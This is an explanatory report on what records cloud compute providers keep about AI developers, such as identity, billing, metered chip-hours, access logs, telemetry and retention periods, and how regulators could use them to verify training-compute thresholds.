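# Cloud compute providers' customer records and their use in overseeing AI developers

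## Who supplies computing power to AI developers, and why would a regulator want the supplier's records?

Cloud compute providers rent out computing power over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest, and their customers range from individuals to the companies that train the most capable AI models. To run the service and bill for it, a provider has to record who each customer is, which machines they use and for how long. Since about 2023, researchers and governments have considered whether these records could help in overseeing AI developers, much as bank records help in policing money laundering. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) made the fullest early case for the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They use "compute provider" for any firm that makes large-scale computing hardware available for AI work, including firms such as Meta that mostly supply their own teams.

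### How a developer gets hold of computing power

Training or running an AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, each counted as one operation. An AI accelerator is a chip that performs many operations at once, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. A node is a single computer, often containing several accelerators. Network links join nodes into a cluster that can work on one task, and a data centre houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling. When Heim and colleagues wrote, training a large model required chips in one place, which is one reason frontier development had gathered in a few very large facilities.

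Customers can get access to this hardware in several ways, which differ in how much of it the supplier controls. A customer with modest needs rents a virtual machine, which is one of several simulated computers that the provider's software creates on a physical one, and has no control over that software. A customer that rents whole machines ("bare metal") gets the physical computers without that software and installs its own operating system, although the provider still owns, powers and connects them. Both arrangements are infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents processing, storage and networking and runs software of its choice. Someone who uses a finished chatbot is not an IaaS customer, and Heim and colleagues exclude services of that kind from their proposal.

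Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level, can rent whole facilities. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. SpaceX still owns the site and the chips. The price was $1.25 billion a month, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research group Epoch AI estimates who uses the world's AI chips.

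A developer that leases can get its chips and its building from different companies. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips and places them in dedicated buildings that other companies run for it. According to the trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic commits to the building before the chips, its equipment leases from the chip company Broadcom run for five years, and some of its power and facility contracts run for twenty. The first such site opened in 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a comparable deal in Ohio. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data center in US* reports that OpenAI has a 20-year lease on a data centre that SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will own and that could grow to 8 gigawatts. Before the signing, ServerNews' *OpenAI рассматривает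 аренду кампуса ЦОД в Огайо мощностью 10 ГВт* (2026) described OpenAI as the party that would control the computing equipment inside.

Deals like these have no obvious "provider." The landlord knows the tenant and the power bill, and the chip lessor knows what it delivered. An operating contractor, or the developer itself, may hold the daily logs of what the machines did. A regulator applying a rule written for ordinary cloud customers could find that no single company holds all the records a cloud provider would normally have.

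The remaining option is for a developer to own all its computing hardware or belong to a company that does. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026) mainly use hardware that their parent companies own.

### How much of it is rented

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) has the best public figures on the computing capacity available to five frontier developers at the end of 2025, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips. The ranges are 90% intervals. The ownership column draws on Epoch AI's methodology.

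| Developer | Capacity, end of 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Cloud companies, in 2026 mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Cloud companies, in 2025 mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Its parent, Meta |
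| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Its parent, SpaceX |

By the middle estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together account for about 48% of the total, and Epoch AI states that cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity those two use. So at the end of 2025, roughly half of this frontier computing power came from an outside supplier, and the other half came from within the developer's own corporate group. The split is approximate because SpaceXAI and possibly Meta also rented a little from outside.

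Contracts from 2026 suggest that the half supplied by outside companies is growing fast. Anthropic's prospectus for a stock-market listing, as amended on 2 November 2026, lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Regardless of how much it uses, Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion over the life of their contract, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). A series of deals with SpaceX could total $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). By comparison, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to a Global Data Center Hub headline.

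The suppliers also rent from one another. Google sells capacity to Anthropic and has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month starting in October 2026, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft rents some of its GPU capacity from third parties, as Sean notes. The company that bills a developer therefore does not always run the machines the developer uses.

### Why a regulator might want a second source

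Most of what governments know about frontier AI development comes from the developers. Heim and colleagues argue that this self-reporting may become less reliable as the incentives to obscure the results grow. Their argument does not depend on assuming that any particular company lies, because any company has a reason to count in its own favour when a costly duty depends on a number it reports. A regulator with no other evidence cannot easily tell when a company has done this.

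Epoch AI's difficulty in estimating developers' computing power shows how thin the independent evidence is. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet over time. To estimate Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, Epoch AI had to start from a figure of 1.4 gigawatts in a memo that OpenAI, a direct competitor, wrote for its investors. That figure would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only about 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI offers several possible explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year, and gives a range whose top is twice its bottom. Anthropic's suppliers would not need to estimate, because they know how many chips they provided. Their financial filings make a little of this information public, but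 unevenly. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, points out that SpaceX's prospectus lists the monthly price of its Anthropic contract, while Google and Amazon report their larger deals only as part of company-wide totals.

The number that matters most in law is often the training compute threshold. This is a quantity of operations used in training a model, above which a legal duty applies, such as notifying a government or publishing a safety plan. The European Union and California have both written thresholds of this kind into law. Legislators reach for them because operations are countable and because the most capable models have generally needed a great many. A rough count needs four quantities:

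operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

A training run on 100,000 H100 chips would cross a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days. This assumes, for illustration, that each chip achieves 40% of its peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any training run known to Epoch AI when it compiled its key findings.

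A provider normally knows the number and type of chips a customer used and how long they ran. It does not automatically know what the customer did with them, so a regulator needs both the provider's records and the developer's own account. Heim and colleagues imagine a developer that has used enough computing power to cross a threshold but says it trained several smaller models, each below the threshold. The provider compares this statement with the actual pattern of use and flags any inconsistency for investigation.

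Going to the suppliers is also efficient. One provider typically serves several AI firms, and it can identify the few customers whose usage is large enough to matter, sparing the rest from scrutiny. Governments already use private companies as intermediaries. Airlines check passengers' identities and keep records on them, and banks keep records and look for illicit payments. Heim and colleagues observe that there are far fewer providers able to support frontier work than there are banks.

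This second source is more independent for some developers than for others. If Google DeepMind understated its training runs, the supplier's records that might reveal this would belong to Google. Heim and colleagues want their proposals to cover internal supply, so that a company cannot avoid them by declining to call itself a customer. That would extend the rules to these companies without making their records independent, which seems a serious limit for about half of the capacity in the table above.

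Even an outside supplier has its own interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, buy its products and compete with it, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they may learn things about its business that help them compete, as Forlini reports. A provider may be slow to report a customer because it has invested in it, or too quick because it competes with it. Billing is the main reason the records are fairly accurate, because a provider that overstates usage invites a dispute and one that understates it loses money. This incentive is weaker in contracts like Anthropic's with Google and Amazon, where the customer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity.

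### What a provider could do for a regulator

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers. As securers, they would protect models and training data from theft by guarding their premises, keeping hardware up to date and defending their networks. As record keepers, they would collect and store high-level information about customers and their use of the infrastructure. As verifiers, they would check a customer's identity, what kind of work it is running or how much computing power it has used. As enforcers, they would slow, limit or cut off access for customers that broke the rules.

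The authors judged some of these roles more practical than others in 2024. They rated record keeping "highly feasible" because providers were already doing much of it. Existing security was probably good enough against opportunistic attackers but not against expert, well-funded ones. Verifying a customer's identity, broad type of work and total computing power looked feasible. Providers could not verify finer details, such as which data went into a model, unless they could see the customer's code or data. A provider could easily close an account, but it would need similar access to single out one dangerous model among a customer's activities.

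Record keeping is different from reporting and verification. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 accelerators for three months. The provider keeps records when its systems log the account, the machines and the hours, which involves no judgement about the customer. If a rule obliges the provider to send some of this information to an authority, the provider is reporting. If the developer declares that the machines only served an existing model to users, and the provider checks that claim against how the hardware behaved, the provider is verifying. A government can require record keeping alone. Heim and colleagues think that in many cases the provider should hold the information and release it only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant, with routine reporting for cases like very large training runs. They wrote while Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that called for such reports,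 was in force. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

They give three purposes for keeping records. One is visibility into AI development as a whole. A government could use combined, anonymised usage figures to see how fast demand for computing power is growing, which sectors use it and whether universities and smaller firms are falling behind. This is the least intrusive use of the records, but it doesn't help in checking a particular company because the figures don't identify customers.

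The second purpose is to link computing use to real people and firms. A regulator may want to confirm that a customer using very large amounts of computing power is who it claims to be and has any certificates the law requires. A government enforcing sanctions may want to confirm that the customer is not acting for a sanctioned person or firm. These checks matter less for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose large contracts are public knowledge, than for an unknown customer whose usage suddenly looks like that of a frontier developer.

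The third purpose is tracing responsibility after an incident. If an AI system malfunctions and causes financial loss or physical harm, investigators need to find out where the fault arose and who developed and deployed the system. A developer acting unlawfully may not have kept adequate records, so Heim and colleagues favour legislation requiring the provider to keep records too. Regulators could obtain high-level usage data on request, but the detailed records would stay confidential unless enforcement or court proceedings required them.

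## What records do providers hold about their customers?

A provider starts keeping records when a customer opens an account. Heim and colleagues sorted these records into five groups. Customer information includes names, addresses, card details and the devices used to log in. Billing-related technical information covers the hardware a customer requested and how many hours they used it. Cluster-level information includes power draw and the traffic between nodes, and node-level information shows how busy each accelerator and its memory are. Workload-level information is the customer's own code, data and training settings. They judged that providers already collected customer, billing and cluster-level information, and that some also collected node-level information. Providers typically could not inspect or keep workload-level information.

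This inventory draws on the published privacy policies of six companies (AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Lambda Labs and FluidStack) and on six interviews with large and small providers between October 2023 and February 2024. Privacy policies are better evidence of what a company reserves the right to collect than of what it does collect. They also leave out most telemetry, such as the power draw of a rack of chips, because they deal with information about people. The claims about telemetry therefore rely on the interviews and on research that Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have released about their own clusters. Six interviews is a small sample for a whole industry, but a company could hardly run a large cluster without measuring whether it works. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also treats existing records as covering the core indicators that monitoring needs, but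 it cites earlier work for this point.

### Identity and account data

AWS's *Privacy Notice* (2025) lists what Amazon's cloud business may collect about the people who open and run accounts: names, postal and email addresses, phone numbers, locations, tax numbers, usernames and roles, government-issued identification, corporate and financial information, and details of colleagues at the same organisation. Google's cloud privacy notice of April 2026 has a shorter list of account information: usernames, names, contact details and job titles. Providers need these details to make contracts, send invoices, work out tax and know who may give instructions about an account.

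Customers supply most of this information themselves, so it is the easiest kind of record to falsify. Heim and colleagues concluded that customers could fake much of it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed identity checks at a time when US cloud providers had no obligation to verify who a customer was before giving it access to advanced AI computing power. A provider's contract can require the customer to identify itself accurately. In CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, which CoreWeave filed with the US securities regulator in 2025, the customer promises that it has done so. This promise gives CoreWeave grounds to act if it is false, but does not oblige anyone to check whether it is true.

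The biggest gap in providers' records is ownership. A shell company can give its true name, address and bank account while concealing who controls it. AWS, Google and CoreWeave do not list beneficial owners among the information they collect in their privacy notices, although AWS's "corporate and financial information" could include them. The providers may also hold ownership documents that the notices don't mention, since privacy notices cover information about people, not companies. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, where banks investigate risky customers more closely and may commission reports on the people behind them. Very few customers rent enough hardware to train a frontier model, so a provider could afford to do this for each of them.

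One customer can also appear in a provider's records as several. AWS notes that someone who has used more than one email address may have more than one account. Before a provider can total a company's use of computing power, it has to work out which accounts belong to that company.

### Billing and payment

Payment records show who pays and how. Microsoft defines payment data as the information a customer provides when buying online, which may include a card number and security code, a name, a billing address and other financial data. Google keeps records of charges, payments and billing problems. AWS's invoices also list purchases, discounts and tax. According to CoreWeave's *Privacy Policy* (2026), outside payment processors handle the payment details, and CoreWeave does not store full financial account information. Anyone tracing payments for a CoreWeave account might therefore also need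 the processor's records.

Payment data is harder to fake than a name because the provider has to receive the money. A thief can use a stolen card for a few days, but can't pay a nine-figure invoice with it. However, payment records identify only the payer, which may be an investor, a parent company or a reseller paying for machines that someone else uses.

The size of a bill is also a poor guide to what hardware the customer used. Large customers negotiate their prices, and the CoreWeave agreement makes pricing and the terms of each order confidential. The agreement also allows for "bulk credits", which a customer buys in advance and later spends on whichever machines it wants, so neither side knows at the time of payment what the credits will be used for.

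### Metered usage

Usage meters link the payments to particular machines. The basic fields are the type of hardware, how much of it the customer had and for how long. According to AWS's *Product details*, a customer's cost and usage report has columns describing the product behind each expense. The pricing columns draw on a price list that omits spot instances (spare machines that AWS sells cheaply and can take back), upfront annual fees and the monthly fees on reservations. To fully understand the report of a customer with a long reservation, a reader therefore also needs the contract.

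Many providers also meter storage and the volume of data leaving their network, because they charge for both. These meters don't record what the data contains. An earlier version of CoreWeave's *Privacy Policy* lists processor and memory usage, storage capacity and system-level metrics among the information the company may collect.

In addition to billing records, providers usually keep an allocation log of which physical machines they assigned to which customer and when. They need it to avoid giving two customers the same machine. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes combining these logs with billing and usage records, under a unique identifier for each customer, so that auditors can work out how many operations each customer's hardware could have performed.

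Metered usage is the best evidence a provider has. Egan and Heim point out that providers bill by the chip-hour (one accelerator for one hour), which is easy to convert into a number of operations. Heim and colleagues rate these records "highly difficult or impossible" for a customer to alter, because the provider's own systems generate them. A customer can split its work between accounts or providers, but within one account it cannot make 10,000 chips look like 1,000. The provider could falsify the records, because it controls the metering system.

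### Access logs

Each time someone logs in or gives an instruction, the provider's systems record where it came from. AWS automatically collects IP addresses, the name of the internet service provider, the type of device and browser, time-zone settings and the device's location. CoreWeave collects IP addresses, operating systems, browser language and access times, among other things. The main purpose is security. If an administrator always logs in from Seattle, a login from another country may mean that someone has stolen the password.

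Providers keep separate records of administrative actions. Customers with large clusters rarely start machines by hand. Their software sends commands through an application programming interface (API) to create, resize or delete resources. According to AWS documentation, its CloudTrail service logs these commands, and most of the APIs that support CloudTrail also report usage figures to a monitoring service. Google records a customer's settings and configurations, including the identifiers and attributes of each resource. Together these records can show when a customer assembled and dismantled a cluster and who had permission to use it.

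A customer can disguise where a command came from, though it cannot erase the record that the command arrived. Routing a connection through a computer in another country changes the IP address, and anyone can change the language or time zone on a laptop. Even undisguised IP addresses may show little about a large developer, because most of its commands come from its own servers rather than directly from people.

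CoreWeave also logs visits to its offices and data centres. These records can include a visitor's name and company, badge details, access times, video and biometric information. They would contain little about an ordinary cloud customer, who never visits the sites, but more about a developer whose engineers install and repair equipment there.

### Telemetry from clusters and nodes

Cluster telemetry describes how groups of machines behave. Heim and colleagues cite as examples power consumption and the network capacity in use between nodes, and found that providers already collected both to keep the service running properly. A sudden drop in power consumption may mean a job has crashed, and a congested link can slow thousands of chips that are waiting for one another.

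Node telemetry comes from inside individual computers and includes how much of each accelerator's processing capacity is in use and how quickly data moves in and out of its memory. Heim and colleagues were less sure how widely providers collected it. They said that existing tools could collect it and that some providers did. In the interviews, providers said they often used measurements of both kinds to understand what customers were running and to improve their services.

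CoreWeave gives customers some telemetry for their own monitoring. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, can import CoreWeave's measurements with tags that identify the container (a packaged program), the pod (a group of containers that run together) and the namespace (a label that divides a cluster between teams or projects). The tags make it possible to follow one project's use within a much larger account. Datadog is replacing this connection in January 2027, and customers will have to rebuild their dashboards because the new one uses different names for the measurements. A regulator that wanted comparable telemetry from several providers would face similar inconsistencies on a larger scale.

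Customers have ways to influence telemetry that don't work on a bill. They could add pointless calculations, pause a job at intervals or change how the machines communicate, so that the measurements look like another kind of work. Heim and colleagues expect this to reduce performance. Even a modest slowdown is expensive on a cluster that costs millions of dollars a week, though a customer with a strong reason to hide its work might accept it.

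Telemetry is also useful for oversight only if the provider can connect it to a customer. Microsoft's *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, its guidance for business customers, places use and performance data in a category called service-generated data, most of which carries pseudonymous identifiers. According to Microsoft's *Understand data lifecycle*, the personal data in this category is mostly machine-generated numbers that can be linked to users, so Microsoft can still trace it to them. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta is more restrictive. CoreWeave may monitor Meta's use and compile statistics from CoreWeave's logs and instruments. It owns those statistics but may use them for internal business purposes only if they don't identify Meta. CoreWeave must know which machines Meta has to bill for them, but it has less reason to keep detailed performance data under Meta's name.

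### Fraud and abuse records

Cloud providers are attractive targets for fraud because on-demand customers often pay at the end of the month, after they have used the service. Someone with a stolen card can use a large amount of computing power before the cardholder notices, and the provider then has to absorb the loss. To prevent this, providers have built up a second set of records, mostly by combining the account, payment and access data they already hold.

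Providers begin checking customers at sign-up. AWS may hold identification that customers give to verify who they are. CoreWeave may share information with outside partners to find more public information about a person. Microsoft uses administrators' names, phone numbers and email addresses to run the account and to detect and prevent fraud.

Some providers also collect information about whether customers are likely to pay. AWS receives credit histories from credit bureaus, may use scoring methods to assess credit risk, and hires other companies to assess credit and compliance risks. It also exchanges information with other companies to prevent fraud. Google checks certain customers before extending credit to them. A start-up that wants to rent thousands of accelerators on credit is therefore likely to be asked about its finances, and its answers could help a regulator find out who is funding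 it.

Device signals help link accounts that appear unrelated. If ten accounts with ten different names log in from the same laptop, one person probably controls them all. Google usually keeps device identifiers, cookie identifiers, IP addresses and usage logs when it has reason to suspect fraud or abuse. CoreWeave may collect a precise location from GPS, mobile-phone masts or Wi-Fi where fraud prevention or security strictly requires it. The same signals could reveal an AI developer that had split a large project between accounts. They would link accounts only within one provider, unless providers compared their data.

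Google uses algorithms to recognise patterns in its service data, and its staff review some of the data by hand. A risk score or suspicion flag from such a process is the provider's guess about what a customer may do, unlike an invoice, which records something that happened. The companies do not publish how they calculate these scores. A regulator that received a score without the data behind it could not test it. The score may also have nothing to do with AI safety, since the provider designed it to predict unpaid bills.

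Requests for more capacity leave another useful record. Cloud accounts normally begin with quotas on how many machines of each type they can run, and the quotas for the most powerful accelerators tend to be low. A customer that wants more must request it, and the provider may ask why. AWS keeps what customers write in support tickets, questionnaires and other request forms, and Google keeps records of customers' communications with it. These records can therefore include a dated explanation, in the customer's own words, of what it wanted the hardware for. An investigator can later compare that explanation, which may be untrue, with what happened. In June 2026, Microsoft also added provisions on "excessive use" to the general terms for its online services.

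Providers already work out what customers are doing, most clearly when they look for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Mining means running repetitive calculations in return for digital coins. It seldom earns enough to cover a cloud bill, but it is profitable on a stolen card or a hijacked account because somebody else pays. Google and Microsoft forbid customers to mine without prior written approval. Amazon's GuardDuty service flags virtual machines that contact internet addresses associated with cryptocurrency. Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection, introduced in 2022, scans a virtual machine's memory from outside for signs of mining software. Both security products protect customers from intruders and the provider from unpaid bills.

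Mining is easy to detect, though, because miners tend to use well-known programs and connect to well-known addresses, which a detector can match exactly. A company training a new model uses its own code and has no need to contact a suspicious address. A false report to a regulator about a frontier developer could also start an investigation, whereas a provider that wrongly suspends a small account can apologise and restore it. Automatic abuse checks mostly deal with small customers whom the provider has never met. A developer that signs a billion-dollar contract will have gone through lawyers and a sales team instead.

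### How the providers' notices compare

Four companies' published notices and definitions give the following picture. Microsoft's entries reflect its documentation in 2024.

| Provider | Identity and payment | Usage and technical data | Fraud and security | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, February 2025 | Names, contact details, government identification, cards and bank accounts, tax numbers, credit history | API calls, usage metrics, diagnostic reports, IP addresses, devices, locations | Fraud and abuse detection, credit-risk scoring, exchange of fraud data with other companies | "Content" that customers process, store or host |
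| Google Cloud, April 2026 | Names, usernames, contact details, job titles, charges and payments | Settings, resource identifiers, usage, performance, errors, IP addresses, device identifiers | Credit checks, pattern-finding algorithms, extra logs where it suspects fraud | "Customer Data" and "Partner Data" |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Administrators' names, phone numbers and emails, card details, billing addresses | Use and performance data, mostly with pseudonymous identifiers | Administrator and payment data help to detect fraud | "Customer Data", including software and virtual machine images |
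| CoreWeave, February 2026 | Names, companies, addresses, emails, phone numbers; payment processors hold the full payment details | System performance, feature usage, IP addresses, operating systems, access times | Precise location where strictly necessary | "Customer Data" that it processes for customers |

The four lists look very similar, and their differences are partly due to how they were drafted. AWS gives long lists of examples where Google gives short categories, so Google may still hold records that are missing from its column. None of the four lists mentions a cluster's power draw or an accelerator's utilisation. Those measurements could fall under "performance" or "usage metrics", or outside the notice because they describe machines. The notices are therefore better evidence about identity and access records than about telemetry.

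Heim and colleagues include 2022 policies from two smaller companies, Lambda Labs and FluidStack, in their sample. They list the data that providers typically collect but not which company collects what, so their work cannot show whether smaller providers keep less information about their customers.

The published terms have changed little since that study. Google's 2026 notice lists the same five categories of service data as Google (2023), word for word, but it widens an exception. In 2023 an educational customer could sign an addendum that let it, rather than Google, decide the purposes for which service data about its users could be used. By 2026 customers could sign such an addendum for other cloud services as well. Google still holds the data, but a customer that signs has more say over it, which could complicate a request from a regulator. CoreWeave's current policy refers generally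 to system performance and no longer mentions processors, memory and storage capacity, but this change is not evidence that CoreWeave measures less.

The larger change since 2024 is in how developers rent, with deals like Anthropic's splitting the records between several companies.

### Where usage records end and customer content begins

Providers distinguish records about a customer's use from the customer's own material. That material includes code, training data, model weights and the settings for a training run, such as how quickly a model adjusts to its data. A provider can know that a customer stored 40 terabytes without knowing whether they were books, medical images or the weights of a finished model.

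Contracts restrict providers' access to customers' data as much as technology does. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta bars CoreWeave from accessing, using or sharing the material that Meta uploads or creates, except as necessary to provide the service or as the law requires. It also frees CoreWeave from any duty to check that material for legal problems. Microsoft says it does not open customer data to find out which parts are personal, and instead assumes that all of it contains personal data. In its guidance on sensitive data, Microsoft states that it has "little or no insight" into whether customers use its Azure cloud to process such data.

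The exceptions to these promises are wide. CoreWeave may access information, and disclose it to a government body, to comply with a court order or subpoena, investigate credible security risks, deal with fraud or technical problems, or answer a support request. It must warn Meta first where the law allows. In many ordinary rentals the provider can look at a customer's data, as Google does when it scans memory for mining software. Confidential computing removes much of that ability by hiding data from the provider even while a chip is processing it.

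Some information about a customer's work can reach the provider's records without anyone inspecting a file. An engineer who reports a crash may attach an error log that names the model and the size of the cluster. CoreWeave's policy covers support messages, conversations with customers on the messaging service Slack, and the inputs and outputs of its service tools. AWS treats the tags that customers attach to their machines as service usage data, so a revealing tag such as "pretraining-run-3" would count as usage data, even though the training code would not. Heim and colleagues warn that collecting and analysing some kinds of detailed telemetry could also expose details of the customer's data.

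### How the view changes with the form of rental

Providers can collect the most usage data when they rent out virtual machines. The hypervisor, the software that creates these machines, allocates processor time, memory and network access, so it can measure all three. It can measure less about accelerators. It usually gives a virtual machine direct control of a GPU, because another layer of software would slow the GPU down. The provider may then need a monitoring program inside the customer's virtual machine to measure how busy the GPU is.

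Bare-metal rentals have no hypervisor, but the provider can still measure power and temperature, count the traffic passing through its network switches, and read fault reports from a small management computer inside each server. It can collect more detailed data only if the customer keeps the provider's monitoring software running. Large customers may agree to this because they want failures found quickly. If a customer refuses, the provider still has reliable records of which machines the customer had, but much less information about what those machines did.

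In a leased building, the telemetry stays with the developer or its contractor. The landlord may not know what chips are inside, and the company that leased out the chips may have no connection to them once they are running. If the developer also writes the software that assigns jobs to machines, the allocation log is the developer's own record, so it is not independent evidence.

The location of the hardware can also change whose rules apply to the records. Azure Stack Hub, for example, runs Microsoft's cloud software outside Microsoft's own data centres. If a reseller hosts it, the reseller's privacy practices apply, and Microsoft warns that these may differ from its own. A regulator that asked Microsoft for the usual Azure records could find that some of them belonged to a reseller it didn't know about.

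Providers tend to have less visibility into larger customers, which complicates oversight. When a student rents one virtual machine, the provider can measure nearly everything, but the developers that most interest regulators have the money and engineers to rent whole machines or buildings and run them with their own software.

### An example: 10,000 accelerators for three months

Suppose a start-up reserves 10,000 bare-metal Nvidia H100 chips from a specialised cloud company for 90 days. That is 1,250 servers with eight chips each, and 21.6 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the reservation costs $54 million. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta is a good guide to the paperwork for such a deal.

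The provider's records begin weeks before the start-up's machines are running. Its sales staff have emails and meeting notes in which the start-up explains what it needs. Its finance team has looked at the start-up's accounts or asked for a large deposit. The start-up has signed a master agreement that gives its legal name and address, and in which it promises that it has described itself accurately and is not on a US sanctions list. An order form lists the type of machine, the number and the dates. Under the CoreWeave agreement, a customer's affiliate can also place orders, so the name on the order form may differ from the name on the master agreement.

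On the first day, the provider assigns 1,250 servers to the customer's account and records this in its allocation log. Administrators create logins and access keys, and the provider's systems record the time and the IP address. Over the next few days, the network meters show a large volume of incoming data, which could be a training dataset, but the meters don't identify what the data is.

Once work begins, power telemetry shows the servers going from idle to busy. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the whole cluster can draw nearly 13 megawatts. Network switches record heavy traffic between the servers. Some chips fail, as always happens in a cluster this large, and each failure produces an alert, a support ticket and a change in the allocation log when the chip is replaced. If the provider uses a 48-hour maintenance window like the one in the CoreWeave agreement,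 power drops for two days and the provider sends the customer a notice explaining why. The window takes up 480,000 chip-hours, about 2% of the reservation.

The bill shows much less of this. The customer pays for the reservation whether the chips are busy or idle, so an invoice for 21.6 million chip-hours shows what the customer could have used. If it rents extra machines on demand, the provider bills it the following month for actual use. Only telemetry can show that, for example, half the cluster sat idle for three weeks because the start-up's software was not ready.

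When the rental ends on day 90, the provider takes the servers back and closes the allocation log. The customer copies out any data it wants to keep, and the network meters record how much it transfers. The customer can ask the provider to delete the rest. The provider keeps the contract, the invoices and some of the logs after the data is gone.

From these records the provider could show who signed the contract, who paid, which machines the start-up had on each day and roughly how heavily it used them. At the chips' peak speed for 8-bit calculations, the start-up could have performed at most about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 21.6 million chip-hours on this cluster. The provider would not know whether the start-up trained one model or twenty, what data it used or whether any of the models worked. It might not know whether all the work was the start-up's own. The CoreWeave agreement forbids the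 customer to rent out the service without written approval, so an approved sublease would leave a written record. If the start-up let another company use half the cluster without approval, the allocation log would still list all 1,250 servers under the start-up's name.

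## How long are the records kept, and who else receives them?

After a customer stops renting servers, the provider keeps some records about it much longer than others. Invoices are kept for years because a tax authority may ask for them, while detailed logs of server activity can be deleted within weeks. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that providers kept records for as long as regulations or their own business needs required, but a regulator can't work out from that when a record will be deleted. AWS, Microsoft and Google publish some specific retention periods in their customer documentation.

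### Activity logs

According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, every AWS account automatically gets a searchable, unalterable record of the past 90 days of administrative actions. To keep records longer, the customer has to set up either a "trail", which copies them into the customer's own storage, or an event data store, a searchable database that AWS charges for. AWS may also charge for every copy that a trail makes after the first. How long an event data store can hold records depends on the pricing plan the customer picks.

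Azure works similarly. According to Microsoft's *Send Azure Monitor activity log data*, Azure keeps activity log entries for 90 days, and customers cannot change or delete them. A sample entry contains the time, the operation, the originating IP address, and the name and email address of the person responsible. Customers can export the entries to a separate workspace that can hold them for up to 12 years. That workspace also keeps them for 90 days by default, so a customer gains very little by exporting its log unless it changes the setting.

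Google Cloud keeps records of administrators' actions, system events and logins for 400 days, and the customer cannot change that period or choose which entries to keep. It keeps other logs, including those from the customer's own programs and those showing who opened which data, for 30 days unless the customer sets a different period.

The difference between 90 and 400 days matters for a training run because the most informative administrative events come at the start. A customer assembles its cluster once and may then change little for months. If it created 10,000 virtual machines on 1 January, that event would drop out of the default AWS history around 1 April, when a three-month training run would be finishing.

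After the default period, any log that remains is usually the customer's own copy. A developer can avoid keeping a long record by leaving the default settings unchanged, and it can generally delete any copy it does keep. Many large companies keep copies to investigate break-ins and satisfy auditors. But a regulator would have to get those copies through the developer's account, which would make them much less independent of the developer than the provider's own records.

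These periods cover what the customer can see, and a provider may keep internal copies for longer. Google keeps most of its service data, meaning personal information it collects while running its cloud, for up to 180 days. It can keep data for more than a year to prevent fraud, protect security or investigate breaches of contract. After deletion, copies also remain in encrypted backups for a limited time. The 180-day figure is unchanged in the October 2026 version of Google's notice, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. AWS's notice, updated in May 2026, sets no fixed periods. AWS keeps personal information for as long as its purposes or the law require.

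### Telemetry

Cloud providers tend to reduce the detail of hardware measurements before deleting them. AWS's monitoring service, CloudWatch, keeps one-minute measurements for 15 days, five-minute measurements for 63 days and hourly measurements for 455 days. A year after a training run, the hourly measurements could still show which machines were busy, but changes within each hour would have been averaged out.

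Azure keeps its standard platform metrics for 93 days. It collects these metrics by default, but a customer must apply a setting to each resource to send a machine's logs to longer-term storage, according to the University of Illinois' guide for its own users, *What is logged in Azure and how long are the logs retained?* A company with thousands of machines would normally automate this if it wanted the logs.

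Power readings from racks and traffic counts from network switches go into the provider's internal systems, and providers' public documentation gives little information about how long they are kept. The same is true of the allocation log, which may be the most useful record of all. A provider has a reason to keep that log for as long as a customer could dispute a bill.

Detailed telemetry also takes up a lot of storage. If a provider took ten measurements per second from each of 100,000 accelerators, it would collect about 86 billion readings a day. An engineer looking for a faulty cable has little use for last year's readings, so a provider that collects telemetry only for maintenance will probably keep a summary and discard the rest.

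### Billing and account records

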